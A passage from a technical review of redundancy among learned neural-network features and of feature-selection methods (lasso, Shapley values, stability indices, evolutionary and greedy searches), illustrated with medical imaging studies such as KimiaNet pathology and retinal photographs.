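Different subsets of the same size performed almost equally well. In ResNet50, subsets with more than about 20% of the features also did about as well as the same number of top principal components. Random mixtures of all the features did clearly worse than the same number of individual features, which fits the earlier evidence that individual features differ from arbitrary mixtures. The CKA between a subset and the full layer was similar on all four collections, although accuracy varied considerably, so CKA was a poor predictor of how many features a task needed.

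Nanda and colleagues also tested what causes this redundancy. Adversarial training increased it, as did pretraining transformers on more photographs. Narrowing the last layer reduced it, and a ResNet50 with only eight features in that layer needed nearly all of them.

Nanda and colleagues found that diffused redundancy changed little when they trained networks with DeCov, a penalty that lowers the correlations between features, or with dropout, which switches off random features during training. This held even when they varied the strength of dropout from 0.1 to 0.8. They had expected both methods to increase diffused redundancy, because each part of the layer has to work without the others. Random subsets of features also worked well in a network whose training had concentrated the most useful information in its first few features. Nanda and colleagues suggest that diffused redundancy may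 be unavoidable in a sufficiently wide layer.

Discarding features reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others. If ten equally common classes all start at 90% accuracy, an average of 81% could mean that every class fell to 81%, or that one fell to zero and the rest didn't change. To distinguish such cases, Nanda and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient of the class accuracies, which is 0 when all classes do equally well and rises with inequality. It increased as they removed features, and a few classes accounted for most of the loss. They didn't test medical images, but a diagnostic network with the same pattern could stop recognizing a rare disease while its overall accuracy barely changed. Anyone who shortens a feature vector should therefore check the accuracy of each class separately.

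### Near-copies in wide layers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, offer an explanation for why random subsets work. They kept a random subset of the last-layer features in trained networks and set the rest to zero, without retraining. About 100 of the 512 features in a network trained on CIFAR10 were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly, as were about 200 of the 1,024 features in a network trained on CIFAR100. Each layer therefore behaved like roughly five copies, which they call clones, of a smaller layer.

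Two further tests supported this description. A weighted sum of the features in a large enough subset reconstructed the full layer almost perfectly, and the small errors were almost uncorrelated, like independent noise. As the subset grew, its error on new images fell toward a floor. The gap above that floor shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of features in the subset, so quadrupling the number of features halves the gap. Averaging repeated measurements of the same quantity reduces error at the same rate.

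Correlation and PCA can both miss near-copies of this kind. Suppose each of 2,000 features equals the diagnosis, coded as 1 for disease and −1 for healthy, plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. If both diagnoses are equally common, any two features have a correlation of only 0.1, so no reasonable cutoff would remove any of them. PCA needs almost 1,900 components to explain 95% of the variance, because most of the variance is noise. A single feature gives the right diagnosis 63% of the time, but the average of any 25 is right 95% of the time, and the average of any 100 almost always. Features can therefore be highly redundant even when their correlations are low, which may be why DeCov had so little effect.

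Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks that had classified all their training images correctly and had trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Casper and colleagues, however, found that wider networks had more redundant features even without such penalties. Both results can be correct because Casper and colleagues counted features that are approximately weighted sums of others, whereas clones require that any sufficiently large subset of a layer's features can replace the whole layer.

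ImageNet is an exception. Even a ResNet50 with 8,192 features in its last layer misclassified about 8% of its training images, and it had no clones. An ordinary ResNet50 could lose 90% of its features in the table above, but that test was less strict. Nanda and colleagues trained new probes for easier tasks and accepted a 10% loss of accuracy, whereas Doimo and colleagues required a subset of features to reproduce everything the layer had learned about 1,000 classes. A medical network has far fewer classes, and one trained on a few thousand images may well classify them all correctly. It could therefore develop clones, although neither study tested this.

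In the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) traces the redundancy to the data. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than a wide layer has features. For instance, the estimated number of independent ways was 12 in the network trained on CIFAR10 and 14 in the one trained on CIFAR100. Once a layer has captured this variation, further features can do little more than repeat it.

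### Evidence from biomedical images

Balluet and colleagues tested the redundancy of learned features as well as handcrafted ones. They trained a small CNN on images of cells in eight classes, mostly stages of division, and gave the 5,184 features from its last convolutional layer to a random forest. They then discarded the least important features step by step. The forest performed best with 88 features on average, reaching 72% accuracy.

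Next they deleted the 100 most important features and repeated the search. The best set now had 108 features on average, and accuracy was 71%. The deleted features had been useful, so others must have carried much of the same information. This is stronger evidence of redundancy than the first result, because a classifier might also need only 88 features if the other 5,096 were worthless.

The exact numbers are much less certain, because the dataset had only 159 images and the size of the best set varied greatly between repetitions, with standard deviations of 48 in the first search and 124 in the second. In the first search, 275 features appeared in at least one of the ten best sets, but only 18 appeared in all of them. The 5,184 features probably also include outputs of the same filters at different positions, which would make some duplication inevitable.

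Balluet and colleagues suggest that biology causes part of the redundancy. When a cell divides, a few regulators change many of its structures at once, so measurements of different structures rise and fall together. Something similar probably happens in disease, where one process can produce several visible signs. Changing the network wouldn't remove this kind of redundancy.

Pruning provides further evidence. In *Feature map quantification*, Zewudie, Xiong and colleagues (2025) pruned a VGG16 that detects active trachoma, an eye infection, in photographs of the inner eyelid. They scored each feature map by its similarity to others and by how much information it appeared to contain, removed the filters with the lowest scores, and retrained the network. It lost 33.4% of its parameters, while its accuracy rose by 0.43 percentage points to 86.9%. This small gain could be due to chance or the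 additional training. Because the score combined similarity with information content, we also can't tell how many of the removed filters were duplicates. Later sections cover the pruning of features from retinal photographs and a retinopathy network whose 64 features reduce to 3.

Many medical networks also have more layers than they need, which is a separate issue from duplication within a layer. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) removed the final blocks of layers from four pretrained architectures and fine-tuned the rest on a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. This made the networks, on average, 3.25 times more parameter-efficient without a significant drop in AUC. The removed layers were evidently unnecessary for this task, but the features in them may all have been different from one another.

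In the same study, a pretrained ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.862 and a pretrained ResNet50 had 0.859, although the standard ResNet18 has only 512 features in its last layer, compared with ResNet50's 2,048. This suggests that 512 features are enough for these chest X-rays, but a random 512 of ResNet50's features might not be, because ResNet18 learned its features as a complete set.

### Redundant, irrelevant and removable features

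The literature sometimes uses "redundant" both for features that duplicate others, which can be highly informative, and for irrelevant features, which carry no information about the task. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy*, found that when a classifier has only a few labelled images per class, the best 1% to 5% of features often match or beat the full set. They call the rest redundant, but adding them beyond a certain point lowered accuracy, which exact copies would be unlikely to do. The features that lowered accuracy vary a lot within each class and hardly differ between classes, and in a small sample they can appear to separate the classes by chance. The effect fades as the number of images grows.

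The evidence from medical images is more limited. With five labelled images for each of five classes, networks pretrained on photographs averaged 39.2% accuracy on skin lesions and 23.9% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 20%. Boosting weakly active features relative to strong ones raised these figures by 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. At least for skin lesions, the networks had probably overemphasized features that matter for photographs, but this test doesn't measure how many features were irrelevant.

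Looking for irrelevant features one at a time is risky. In the four-feature example, if images C and D show disease, feature 1 alone does no better than guessing. But subtracting it from feature 3 gives feature 4, which identifies the disease perfectly. A developer who had only features 1 and 3 would need both.

Redundancy is also different from removability, which means that a feature can be deleted without changing the network's answers. Suppose two identical features both have the value 2, with weights of 50 and −49. Together they add 100 − 98 = 2 to the score. Deleting the second raises the contribution to 100, even though the first contains exactly the same information. Changing the first feature's weight from 50 to 1 brings the contribution back to 2. Conversely, a feature with unique information can be deleted without effect if its weight is zero. Casper and colleagues used constructions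 like these to prove that either property can occur without the other.

Deleting a feature while keeping the weights fixed measures how much the existing classifier relies on it, whereas training a new probe without the feature measures whether the layer still contains its information. Even if a new probe is accurate with only a small subset of features, that subset does not necessarily explain the original classifier, which may use its features quite differently.

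### Too few features and more than enough

A layer in superposition can also have redundant features. If we copy the two features in the earlier example with three findings, the layer has four features, half of them redundant. Each feature still mixes findings, and the layer still can't represent the three findings independently.

In real layers the copies are less exact. Each pattern is spread over many features, and each feature mixes many patterns. We can therefore estimate a pattern's strength from a random subset of features, but with more interference from other patterns. If we keep a random tenth of a layer with 2,048 features, the typical overlap between two patterns' directions rises from about 0.02 to about 0.07. With 25 other patterns active at equal strength, the total interference typically rises from 0.11 to 0.35 times the strength of the pattern we want. A task that depends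 on a few strong patterns can still be done with this much interference, but one that requires many fine distinctions may not be, which could explain why Flowers required so many of ResNet50's features.

A layer may thus be too small for everything it learned from ImageNet and still be much larger than a single diagnosis requires. Discarding redundant features also doesn't make the remaining ones easier to understand, because any that mixed several patterns still do.

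### What redundancy is good for

Redundancy can improve accuracy when several features carry the same information with independent errors, because the decision layer can average the errors out. Doimo and colleagues found that wider networks kept improving after they had classified every training image correctly. They attribute this to the additional features repeating useful patterns instead of fitting accidental ones. But redundancy alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful, because Casper and colleagues found that it also grew with width in networks that had memorised random labels.

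Redundancy also makes a classifier less dependent on any one feature. If noise or an unusual scanner disturbs some features, others may still encode the finding. This helps less when the disturbance affects all the copies, as a change in staining might. Redundancy can preserve a shortcut in the same way, as it may have done in the melanoma classifier.

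## What duplication does to rankings of feature importance

When two features carry the same information, a statement such as "feature 17 drove this diagnosis" can be true of one classifier and false of another that gives every patient the same score. Suppose features 17 and 203 are identical, and the classifier works whenever their weights add up to 2. Here are four ways to divide that total, with the contributions for a patient in whom both features have the value 1.5:

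| Weights of 17 and 203 | Contribution of 17 | Contribution of 203 | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 10 | 4 |

The contributions add up to 3.0 in every row, so the patient's score and the model's accuracy are the same. Which row training produces depends on the penalty that developers add to the loss to keep weights small.

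### How the penalty divides the weight

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. If we write the two weights as 1 + t and 1 − t, that sum is (1 + t)² + (1 − t)² = 2 + 2t², which is smallest at t = 0, so ridge gives both features a weight of 1. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, |1 + t| + |1 − t|, which equals 2 for every t from −1 to 1 and is larger outside that range. It therefore rules out weights of 3 and −1 but allows any non-negative split. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge, gives identical features identical weights, while the lasso allows any split in which the weights don't have opposite signs. Developers like the lasso because it sets many weights to exactly zero and so produces a short list of features.

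Duplicate features in real networks are usually near-copies, and noise then determines which one the lasso keeps. Suppose features 17 and 203 agree on every training patient but one. For that patient, feature 17 is higher by 0.01, and weights of 1 on each feature give a score that is 0.20 too low. Moving all the weight to feature 17 cuts this error to 0.19 and leaves every other patient's score unchanged. The lasso penalty is 2 either way, so the lasso gives weights of 2 and 0. If feature 17 had been lower by 0.01, the weights would have been 0 and 2. With a ridge penalty of equal strength and squared error as the loss, the best weights are about 1.001 and 0.999.

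*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the lasso has exactly one solution, with probability one, when the feature values come from a continuous distribution. The lasso therefore returns one definite list even when features are near-copies, and the list does not show how small a difference decided which were kept. Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso so that correlated features tend to enter or leave the list together. Their upper limit on the gap between two features' weights is proportional to √(1 − r), where r is the correlation, so it falls by about two-thirds as the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

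### Dividing the credit

Even when duplicated features have equal weights, importance measures can make them look unimportant. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.90 if it can use feature 17, feature 203 or both, and 0.70 if it can use neither. Deleting either feature and refitting leaves the AUC at 0.90, so anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though deleting both lowers the AUC by 0.20.

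Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid these zeros by dividing the credit. Imagine adding the features to a model one by one and recording how much each improves performance when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

φⱼ = (1/d!) Σ [ V(features before j, and j) − V(features before j) ]

Here d is the number of features, V is the performance of a model that uses only the listed features, and the sum runs over all d! orders. If feature 17 is added before feature 203, it adds 0.20 and feature 203 adds nothing. In the opposite order, feature 203 adds the 0.20. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 0.10.

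Shapley values split credit equally among identical features, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten identical features are together worth 0.30, and an eleventh, unique feature adds 0.05. Only the first copy added to the model contributes the 0.30, and each copy comes first in a tenth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.03. The eleventh feature ranks first with 0.05. A developer who kept only the top feature would lose the 0.30 and keep the 0.05. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the general result for a linear model. If a feature would have importance β² on its own, then each of d perfect copies has a Shapley value of β²/d, and an importance of zero when measured by deleting it and refitting the model. They conclude that Shapley values offer little beyond deletion, since correlation distorts both.

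SHAP, the most common software for explaining a single prediction of a trained classifier, applies Shapley values to the classifier's output. This requires choosing how to fill in the features that have not yet been added. The marginal approach draws their values from other patients regardless of the known features, while the conditional approach draws values that fit the known features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the two approaches agree when features are uncorrelated and differ when they are correlated. For a classifier with a weight of 2 on feature 17 and 0 on feature 203, the marginal approach gives feature 17 all the credit. The conditional approach gives half to feature 203, even though the classifier ignores it, because knowing feature 203 reveals feature 17. However, the marginal approach tests the classifier on combinations that may never occur in a patient,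 such as a high value for one copy and a low value for the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if retraining can reverse which of two features matters more, no ranking can be faithful (it matches the importances in the model at hand), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose feature 17 matters more than feature 203 in one model, and retraining produces another in which 203 matters more. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say 17. If the ranking is also stable, it puts 17 first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line argument.

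They also retrained gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier, on a standard breast cancer dataset. Two retrained models disagreed about the order of a correlated pair of features up to 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Averaging the importances over 25 retrained models brought the disagreement below 1%, with truly interchangeable features reported as tied. The number of models needed is about 2.7 × (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the real difference in importance and σ is how much that difference varies between retrainings. That means 11 models if Δ is half of σ, and 271 if it is a tenth of σ. The average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, and the one classifier a hospital has installed may differ from it.

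### Equally accurate models with different features

Exact copies of a feature produce an extreme case of what the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 called the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the effect as very common in tabular data. Such models may disagree about individual cases, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that they can also give the same answer using different features. Comparing their predictions wouldn't reveal this difference.

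*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for mapping the whole set of near-optimal models in image classification, but only for one family of networks. The evidence from medical imaging comes mostly from radiomics, where researchers can easily fit hundreds of models to the same table of handcrafted features. Demircioğlu (2022), in *Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model*, combined eight feature selection methods with eight classifiers on 14 public datasets. Of the 882 models compared, 508 (58%) did not differ significantly in AUC from the best model for their dataset. Yet the features they selected had an average similarity of only 0.19 to those selected by the best model, where 1 means identical choices.

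Many of these different features carried related information. When Demircioğlu matched each selected feature with its closest counterpart in the other model, the correlation averaged 0.71. Features correlated at that level share only half their variance, so they are far from duplicates. Most of the datasets had fewer than 300 patients, so the significance test would have missed moderate differences in accuracy, and the true share of equally good models is probably lower than 58%. This hardly helps someone who has to choose a model from such a dataset, because they can't tell from the data which models are better.

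### Measuring whether a selection repeats

Subset stability measures how far repeated runs of a selection method choose the same features. The usual figure is the average Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. For R runs that choose the sets S₁ to S_R,

stability = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

where the sum covers each pair once. If one run picks features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another picks 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six features, and the index is 0.33.

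We can't judge such a number without knowing what random choice would give. Suppose two runs each pick k of n features at random. Each feature in one set has a probability of k/n of being in the other, so the sets share k²/n features on average, and their union contains 2k − k²/n. The expected Jaccard index is therefore approximately

(k²/n) / (2k − k²/n) = k / (2n − k)

Two random sets of 16 features from a layer of 1,024 have a stability of 16/2,032, or about 0.008. Two random sets of 10 from 30 features have a stability of 10/50, or 0.2. A stability of 0.2 is therefore about 25 times the chance level with 1,024 features, but no better than chance with 30.

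The Kuncheva index corrects for the overlap expected by chance. For two sets of k features chosen from n, with r features in common, it equals (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)), which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Two sets of ten that share five features have a Jaccard index of 0.33, but their Kuncheva index is 0.25 if they came from 30 features and 0.50 if they came from 1,024.

*Impact of Radiomics Parameters and Clinical Integration on Prognostication* (Moradmand, Molitoris and colleagues, 2026) used both indices in a study of 752 patients with head and neck cancer. The researchers computed 1,648 features from each CT scan under 20 preparation settings, and compared five selection methods by how well the chosen features predicted two-year survival at a third hospital. The table shows three of the methods. Its middle column converts the Kuncheva index into the number of features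 that two sets of ten would share. Two random sets would share 0.06 on average.

| Method | Kuncheva index | Features shared out of ten | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR (picks features that predict the outcome but not one another) | 0.039 | 0.4 | 0.697 |
| Lasso | 0.014 | 0.2 | 0.692 |
| Graph-FS (groups related features, keeps one per group) | 0.185 | 1.9 | 0.658 |

The two methods with the best predictions chose almost entirely new features each time. Some of this comes from the settings, which change the feature values themselves, rather than from duplication. But the lasso's choices also change when only the patients are resampled. In *Renal Cell Carcinoma Texture Analysis With the KiTS23 Dataset*, the lasso chose six features for kidney tumours, and it picked the most stable one in only 111 of 200 random resamples of the training patients. Repeated evolutionary searches of a network's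 features are also unstable, as the next section describes.

### Grouping before ranking

The obvious remedy is to group correlated features and rank one representative of each group. In the example with eleven features, one copy would represent all ten and rank first with an importance of 0.30.

Perniciano, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *ReSHAPe*, tested such a procedure on 285 handcrafted features from breast ultrasound images, children's chest X-rays and photographs of blood cells. It has two stages, both of which use only the training images:

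1. Compute the rank correlation between all pairs of features and treat any pair at 0.7 or above, in either direction, as redundant. Starting with the feature that has the most such partners, keep it and delete its partners if its distribution is the least skewed among them. Otherwise delete the feature itself. This left 69 features for breast, 55 for chest and 70 for blood cells.
2. Train a classifier, compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value, delete the lowest feature and retrain. Repeat until 25 remain.

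Stage 2 alone would not be enough. If we delete the lowest-ranked of the eleven features one at a time, fewer copies remain to share the 0.30. Once only five copies are left, each has 0.06, so the unique feature, at 0.05, ranks lowest and is deleted next. A developer who wanted two features would end up with two identical ones.

The 25 features did about as well as all 285 on the two radiology datasets. A random forest's F1 rose from 0.892 to 0.906 on breast ultrasound, a difference of about two images in a test set of 156, and from 0.958 to 0.963 on chest X-rays. On blood cells, which fall into eight classes, every classifier lost accuracy, and a linear one fell from 0.940 to 0.879. Skipping grouping improved results for all five classifiers on blood cells but worsened them in six of ten comparisons on the radiology images. The clearest benefit of grouping was speed, because it removed more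 than 200 rounds of retraining.

Perniciano and colleagues also tried choosing the feature most informative about the label, instead of the least skewed, to represent each group. F1 changed by less than 0.02 in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it means that a feature on the final list is often one of several that would have worked about as well. They left an analysis of stability to future work, so we don't know how many of the 25 features would be selected again in a new sample of patients. Grouping doesn't guarantee a repeatable list, since even Graph-FS, the most stable method that Moradmand and colleagues tested, reselected only about two features in ten.

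Reliable measurement is a better reason for choosing a feature to represent its cluster. *Phantom-based evaluation of radiomics feature stability for low-dose CT lung cancer screening* first discards features that vary between scanners or scanner settings, then clusters the rest and keeps one per cluster.

Grouping depends on a correlation cutoff, and two features that are each strongly correlated with a third may be only weakly correlated with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.75, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.125. Keeping only B to represent all three may discard information that only A or C had. A cutoff can also miss redundancy. In the earlier example of 2,000 noisy copies of a diagnosis, any two features had a correlation of only 0.1, so this procedure would put each in its own group. Handcrafted features are often strongly correlated,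 as when bright tissue raises several brightness statistics at once, but features in the last layer of a wide network may be more like the noisy copies.

Instead of naming a representative, one can report the importance of the whole group by deleting it and refitting the model. This gives 0.30 for the ten copies and 0.05 for the unique feature, which is the right order, without identifying which copy matters. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that estimating the importance of a single variable among perfectly correlated ones should be impossible. Reporting by group makes the explanation vaguer, however, since a group may combine spiculation with an irregular shape merely because the two usually occur together.

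Group importance also underestimates a group's usefulness if other groups contain the same information. By this measure, the 100 most useful features in Balluet and colleagues' cell classifier contributed only one percentage point of accuracy, because the remaining features could replace them.

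## Searching a trained network for a small predictive subset

Instead of ranking features, we can look directly for the smallest set that still predicts the diagnosis. Let F be all the features in a layer, A(S) the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the features in S, and ε the loss of accuracy we are willing to accept. The problem is to

minimise |S| subject to A(S) ≥ A(F) − ε

where |S| is the number of features in S. To measure A(S), we can either train a new classifier for each S or keep the original weights and set all the other features to zero.

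Trying every subset of features is impossible. A layer of 1,024 features has about 3.3 × 10²³ different subsets of 10, and testing a million of them per second would take more than 10 billion years. We also don't know the right subset size in advance.

Building the subset from the best single features doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose feature a is the disease signal plus scanner noise, feature b is that noise alone, and feature c is the signal plus a little random noise. Feature c is the best single feature, but a and b are the best pair because a − b gives the signal exactly.

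### Filters, greedy searches and penalties

The problem of finding a small predictive subset is older than deep learning. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) discussed it for text processing, gene expression and chemistry, where datasets can have tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. Researchers have since developed many shortcuts, but none guarantees the best subset.

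Filters are the cheapest, because they score features without training a classifier. A simple filter ranks each feature by its mutual information with the diagnosis, I(f; y), which is the number of bits by which knowing the feature f reduces our uncertainty about the diagnosis y. This tends to select duplicates, since a copy of a good feature scores as well as the original. The mRMR method, short for minimal redundancy and maximal relevance, subtracts a penalty for overlap. *Feature selection based on mutual information* derives it as a practical substitute for measuring how much a whole set of features reveals about the diagnosis, which is hard to do directly. At each step, mRMR adds the feature with the highest value of

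I(f; y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(f; s)

where the sum runs over the features s already in S. Suppose mRMR has already chosen feature 1:

| Feature | Bits about the diagnosis | Bits shared with feature 1 | mRMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | already chosen |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A simple ranking would pick features 1 and 2, which are near-copies, while mRMR picks 1 and 3. But mRMR evaluates features only in pairs, so it would reject the scanner-noise feature b, which has no information about the diagnosis by itself and overlaps with a.

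Greedy searches evaluate features by training classifiers. Forward selection tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats. Choosing 10 of 1,024 features this way means training 10,195 classifiers. In the scanner example, it would start with c and never reach the pair a and b. Backward elimination starts with all the features and repeatedly deletes the least useful one. It would find that pair, because deleting c does no harm while a and b are both present. However, trying every deletion on the way from 1,024 features to 10 means training 524,745 classifiers. Recursive feature elimination, which Perniciano and colleagues used in their second stage, needs less computation because it trains only one classifier per round. Penalties such as the lasso avoid a separate search by setting weights to zero during fitting.

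The choice among these methods may affect repeatability more than accuracy. *Enhanced Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Multimodal Feature Fusion with Radiomics* compared five categories of selection method on handcrafted features and found no significant difference in performance. Recursive elimination with a random forest had the best F1, 83.0% with 100 features, but a stability score of 0.485. A filter that scored features one at a time had an F1 of 81.6% with 20 features and a stability score of 0.897.

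### An evolutionary search on pathology slides

Evolutionary searches keep a population of candidate sets and improve it by recombining the better ones. In *Evolutionary Computation in Action*, Asilian Bidgoli, Rahnamayan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to KimiaNet, a CNN trained to distinguish 30 cancer diagnoses on slides from the public Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). A tissue slide is too large to process at once, so they took about 135 patches from each one and computed 1,024 features per patch. They averaged these features across patches to get one vector per slide. To classify a new slide, they looked up the three training slides with the most similar vectors.

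They ran a separate search for each of nine tumour sites, such as the brain or the urinary tract, where the task was to tell two to four diagnoses apart. The search worked as follows:

1. Create 50 random sets, each with no more than 50 features. Write each set as a string of 1,024 digits, with 1 for a feature in the set and 0 for the rest. The limit of 50 came from a trial run, in which none of the best sets was larger.
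2. Make new sets by crossover, which cuts two strings at the same point and swaps their ends. With eight features, cutting 11000010 and 00101100 in the middle gives 11001100 and 00100010. The parents contain features 1, 2, 7 and 3, 5, 6, and the children contain 1, 2, 5, 6 and 3, 7.
3. Flip a few random digits, which is called mutation. If a set now exceeds the limit, remove features from it at random.
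4. Score every set on two objectives, its size and its mean F1 on the validation slides.
5. Keep the 50 best of the old and new sets, and return to step 2. The search stops after 512,000 evaluations.

With two objectives, there is usually no single best set. A set of 5 features with an F1 of 88% beats a set of 9 with 87%, but a set of 12 with 90% neither beats it nor loses to it. The sets that no other set beats on both objectives form the Pareto front, and each run ends with one such front.

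Because the search is random, each run gives a different front. To narrow the search, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues scored each feature across the fronts of ten runs, giving it one point for every run in which it appeared and a tenth of a point for each set that contained it. A feature that appeared in four sets in one run and one set in another would score 1.4 + 1.1 = 2.5. They then repeated the evolutionary search using only the 30 highest-scoring features for each site. They call the original search coarse and the repeat fine.

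| Features used | Number of values per slide | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All features of all patches | about 138,240 | 81.3% |
| All features, averaged over patches | 1,024 | 83.6% |
| Best sets from the coarse search | 16 | 87.4% |
| Best sets from the fine search | 10 | 89.2% |
| Most frequent features, without a fine search | 10 | 79.6% |

The last row shows why the fine search was necessary. The most frequently chosen features did worse together than all 1,024, although many of them did well individually. Some probably duplicate one another, and others may be useful only in combination with features outside this group.

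The study describes its final representation as 13,800 times smaller than the original, comparing 10 numbers with the 138,240 that represent all the patches of a slide. Averaging the patches reduces the count by a factor of 135, and selecting features reduces it by a further factor of about 100. *EvoPS* (Hashemian and Asilian Bidgoli, 2025) later used an evolutionary search to choose patches instead of features.

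### Where the improvement came from

Discarding 99% of the features improved accuracy partly because KimiaNet learned to separate 30 diagnoses, so many of its features are irrelevant to any one site. The classification method also contributed, because a search for similar slides adds up the differences over all features with equal weight. Irrelevant features therefore make slides look more or less similar by chance. A linear classifier could give those features weights near zero, so it might have gained less from the selection, or nothing.

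The gain also depends heavily on a few slides. The mean F1 weights all 26 diagnoses equally, however rare. Adrenocortical carcinoma had 6 test slides, mesothelioma had 5 and cholangiocarcinoma had 4. F1 for these three was 39, 23 and 25 points higher with the fine search than with the full 1,024 features, which accounts for 61% of the total improvement. The other 23 diagnoses improved by 2.5 points on average, and some got worse. F1 for ovarian cancer, which had only 10 test slides, fell from 94.7% to 90.0%.

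Uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, shows how a smaller feature set can make a rare diagnosis less accurate. Its F1 was 66.7% with all the features, rose to 82.0% after the coarse search, and fell back to 66.7% after the fine one, even as the mean over all diagnoses increased. This is weak evidence because there were only four test slides. Finding two of the four with no false alarms gives an F1 of 66.7%, and finding a third raises it to 85.7%. But *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern after removing 95% of the weights in medical networks, rather than features: rarer classes generally lost more precision.

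Each site also has its own set of features, and ten is the average size. The sets range from 4 features for the brain to 16 for gynaecological cancers, and together the nine sets could contain up to 89 different features. Using separate sets isn't a serious problem in practice, because a pathologist normally knows which organ a biopsy came from. But nobody has shown that ten features can separate all 30 diagnoses, which was KimiaNet's original task.

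No pathologist named the selected features or said what they respond to. But Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues showed that patches with similar values on the gastrointestinal features tended to look alike, which suggests the set as a whole captures visible tissue patterns. *Selection, Visualization, and Interpretation of Deep Features in Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2021) went further and mapped individual features that distinguish two types of lung cancer.

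### How often the search finds the same features

To measure stability, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues took the best set from each of 31 runs and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs. It was 0.048 for the coarse search and 0.278 for the fine one, which they present as a sixfold improvement. But random sets also overlap much more when there are only 30 features to choose from, and the paper doesn't compare its figures with chance. The chance levels below are new calculations for this reference, using the formula k / (2n − k) from the previous section with n = 30 and k equal to the average set size.

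| Tumour site | Features per set | Jaccard index, fine search | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 4 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Endocrine | 12 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Gastrointestinal | 9 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Gynaecological | 16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Liver and pancreas | 9 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Melanoma | 8 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Prostate and testis | 14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Lung | 8 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Urinary tract | 9 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
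| Average | 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Only the brain sets are far more stable than chance. In the fine search, an index of 0.28 for a typical set of ten means that two runs share about 4.3 features, where random choice would give 3.3. In the coarse search, two sets of 16 share about 1.5 features, where random choice from 1,024 would give 0.25. The Kuncheva index therefore roughly doubles, from about 0.08 in the coarse search to 0.15 in the fine search, but remains low.

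These chance levels are approximate because they assume that all the sets for a site are the same size. If one run picks 4 features and another picks 24, random choice gives an expected index of about 0.13, compared with 0.30 when both pick 14. The prostate figure is especially uncertain because a single feature separates prostate from testicular cancer perfectly. Sets of many sizes therefore tie for the best F1, and there is little reason to expect two runs to pick the same size.

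For comparison, *Explainable MRI radiomics identifies a PTEN-associated imaging phenotype in adult gliomas* reports a Jaccard index of 0.250, slightly below that of the fine search. But its sets averaged 50 features from a pool of 3,669, for which the Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.007, and its Kuncheva index was 0.583. Its runs also used different sets of patients, although any two runs shared most of them. Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues varied only the random choices of the search. Their fine search started from a fixed list of 30 features, so its Jaccard index doesn't show how much that list would change with different patients.

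### Greedy pruning on retinal photographs

A simpler method keeps the classifier's original weights. *Post-training Feature Pruning for Fundus Images Classification* (2026) introduced greedy feature pruning for classifying photographs of the back of the eye. The method divides a trained network's final feature vector into small groups of neighbouring features, sets all but one group to zero, and measures how well the classifier separates the training images using that group alone. The score is the average of the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the decision threshold changes.

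The method ranks the groups by this score, starts with a minimum number of top groups, and adds the others in order. Of the sets formed along the way, it keeps the one that performs best on the training images. This takes at most two evaluations per group. On one dataset with 1,024 features, the procedure took 155 seconds when each group was a single feature.

The method is better at removing weak features than redundant ones. Suppose the ranking is A, then a copy of A, then B. The method can keep A alone, A and its copy, or all three, but it can't keep A and B without the copy. It also groups features that are adjacent in the vector, although their order has no meaning in most networks.

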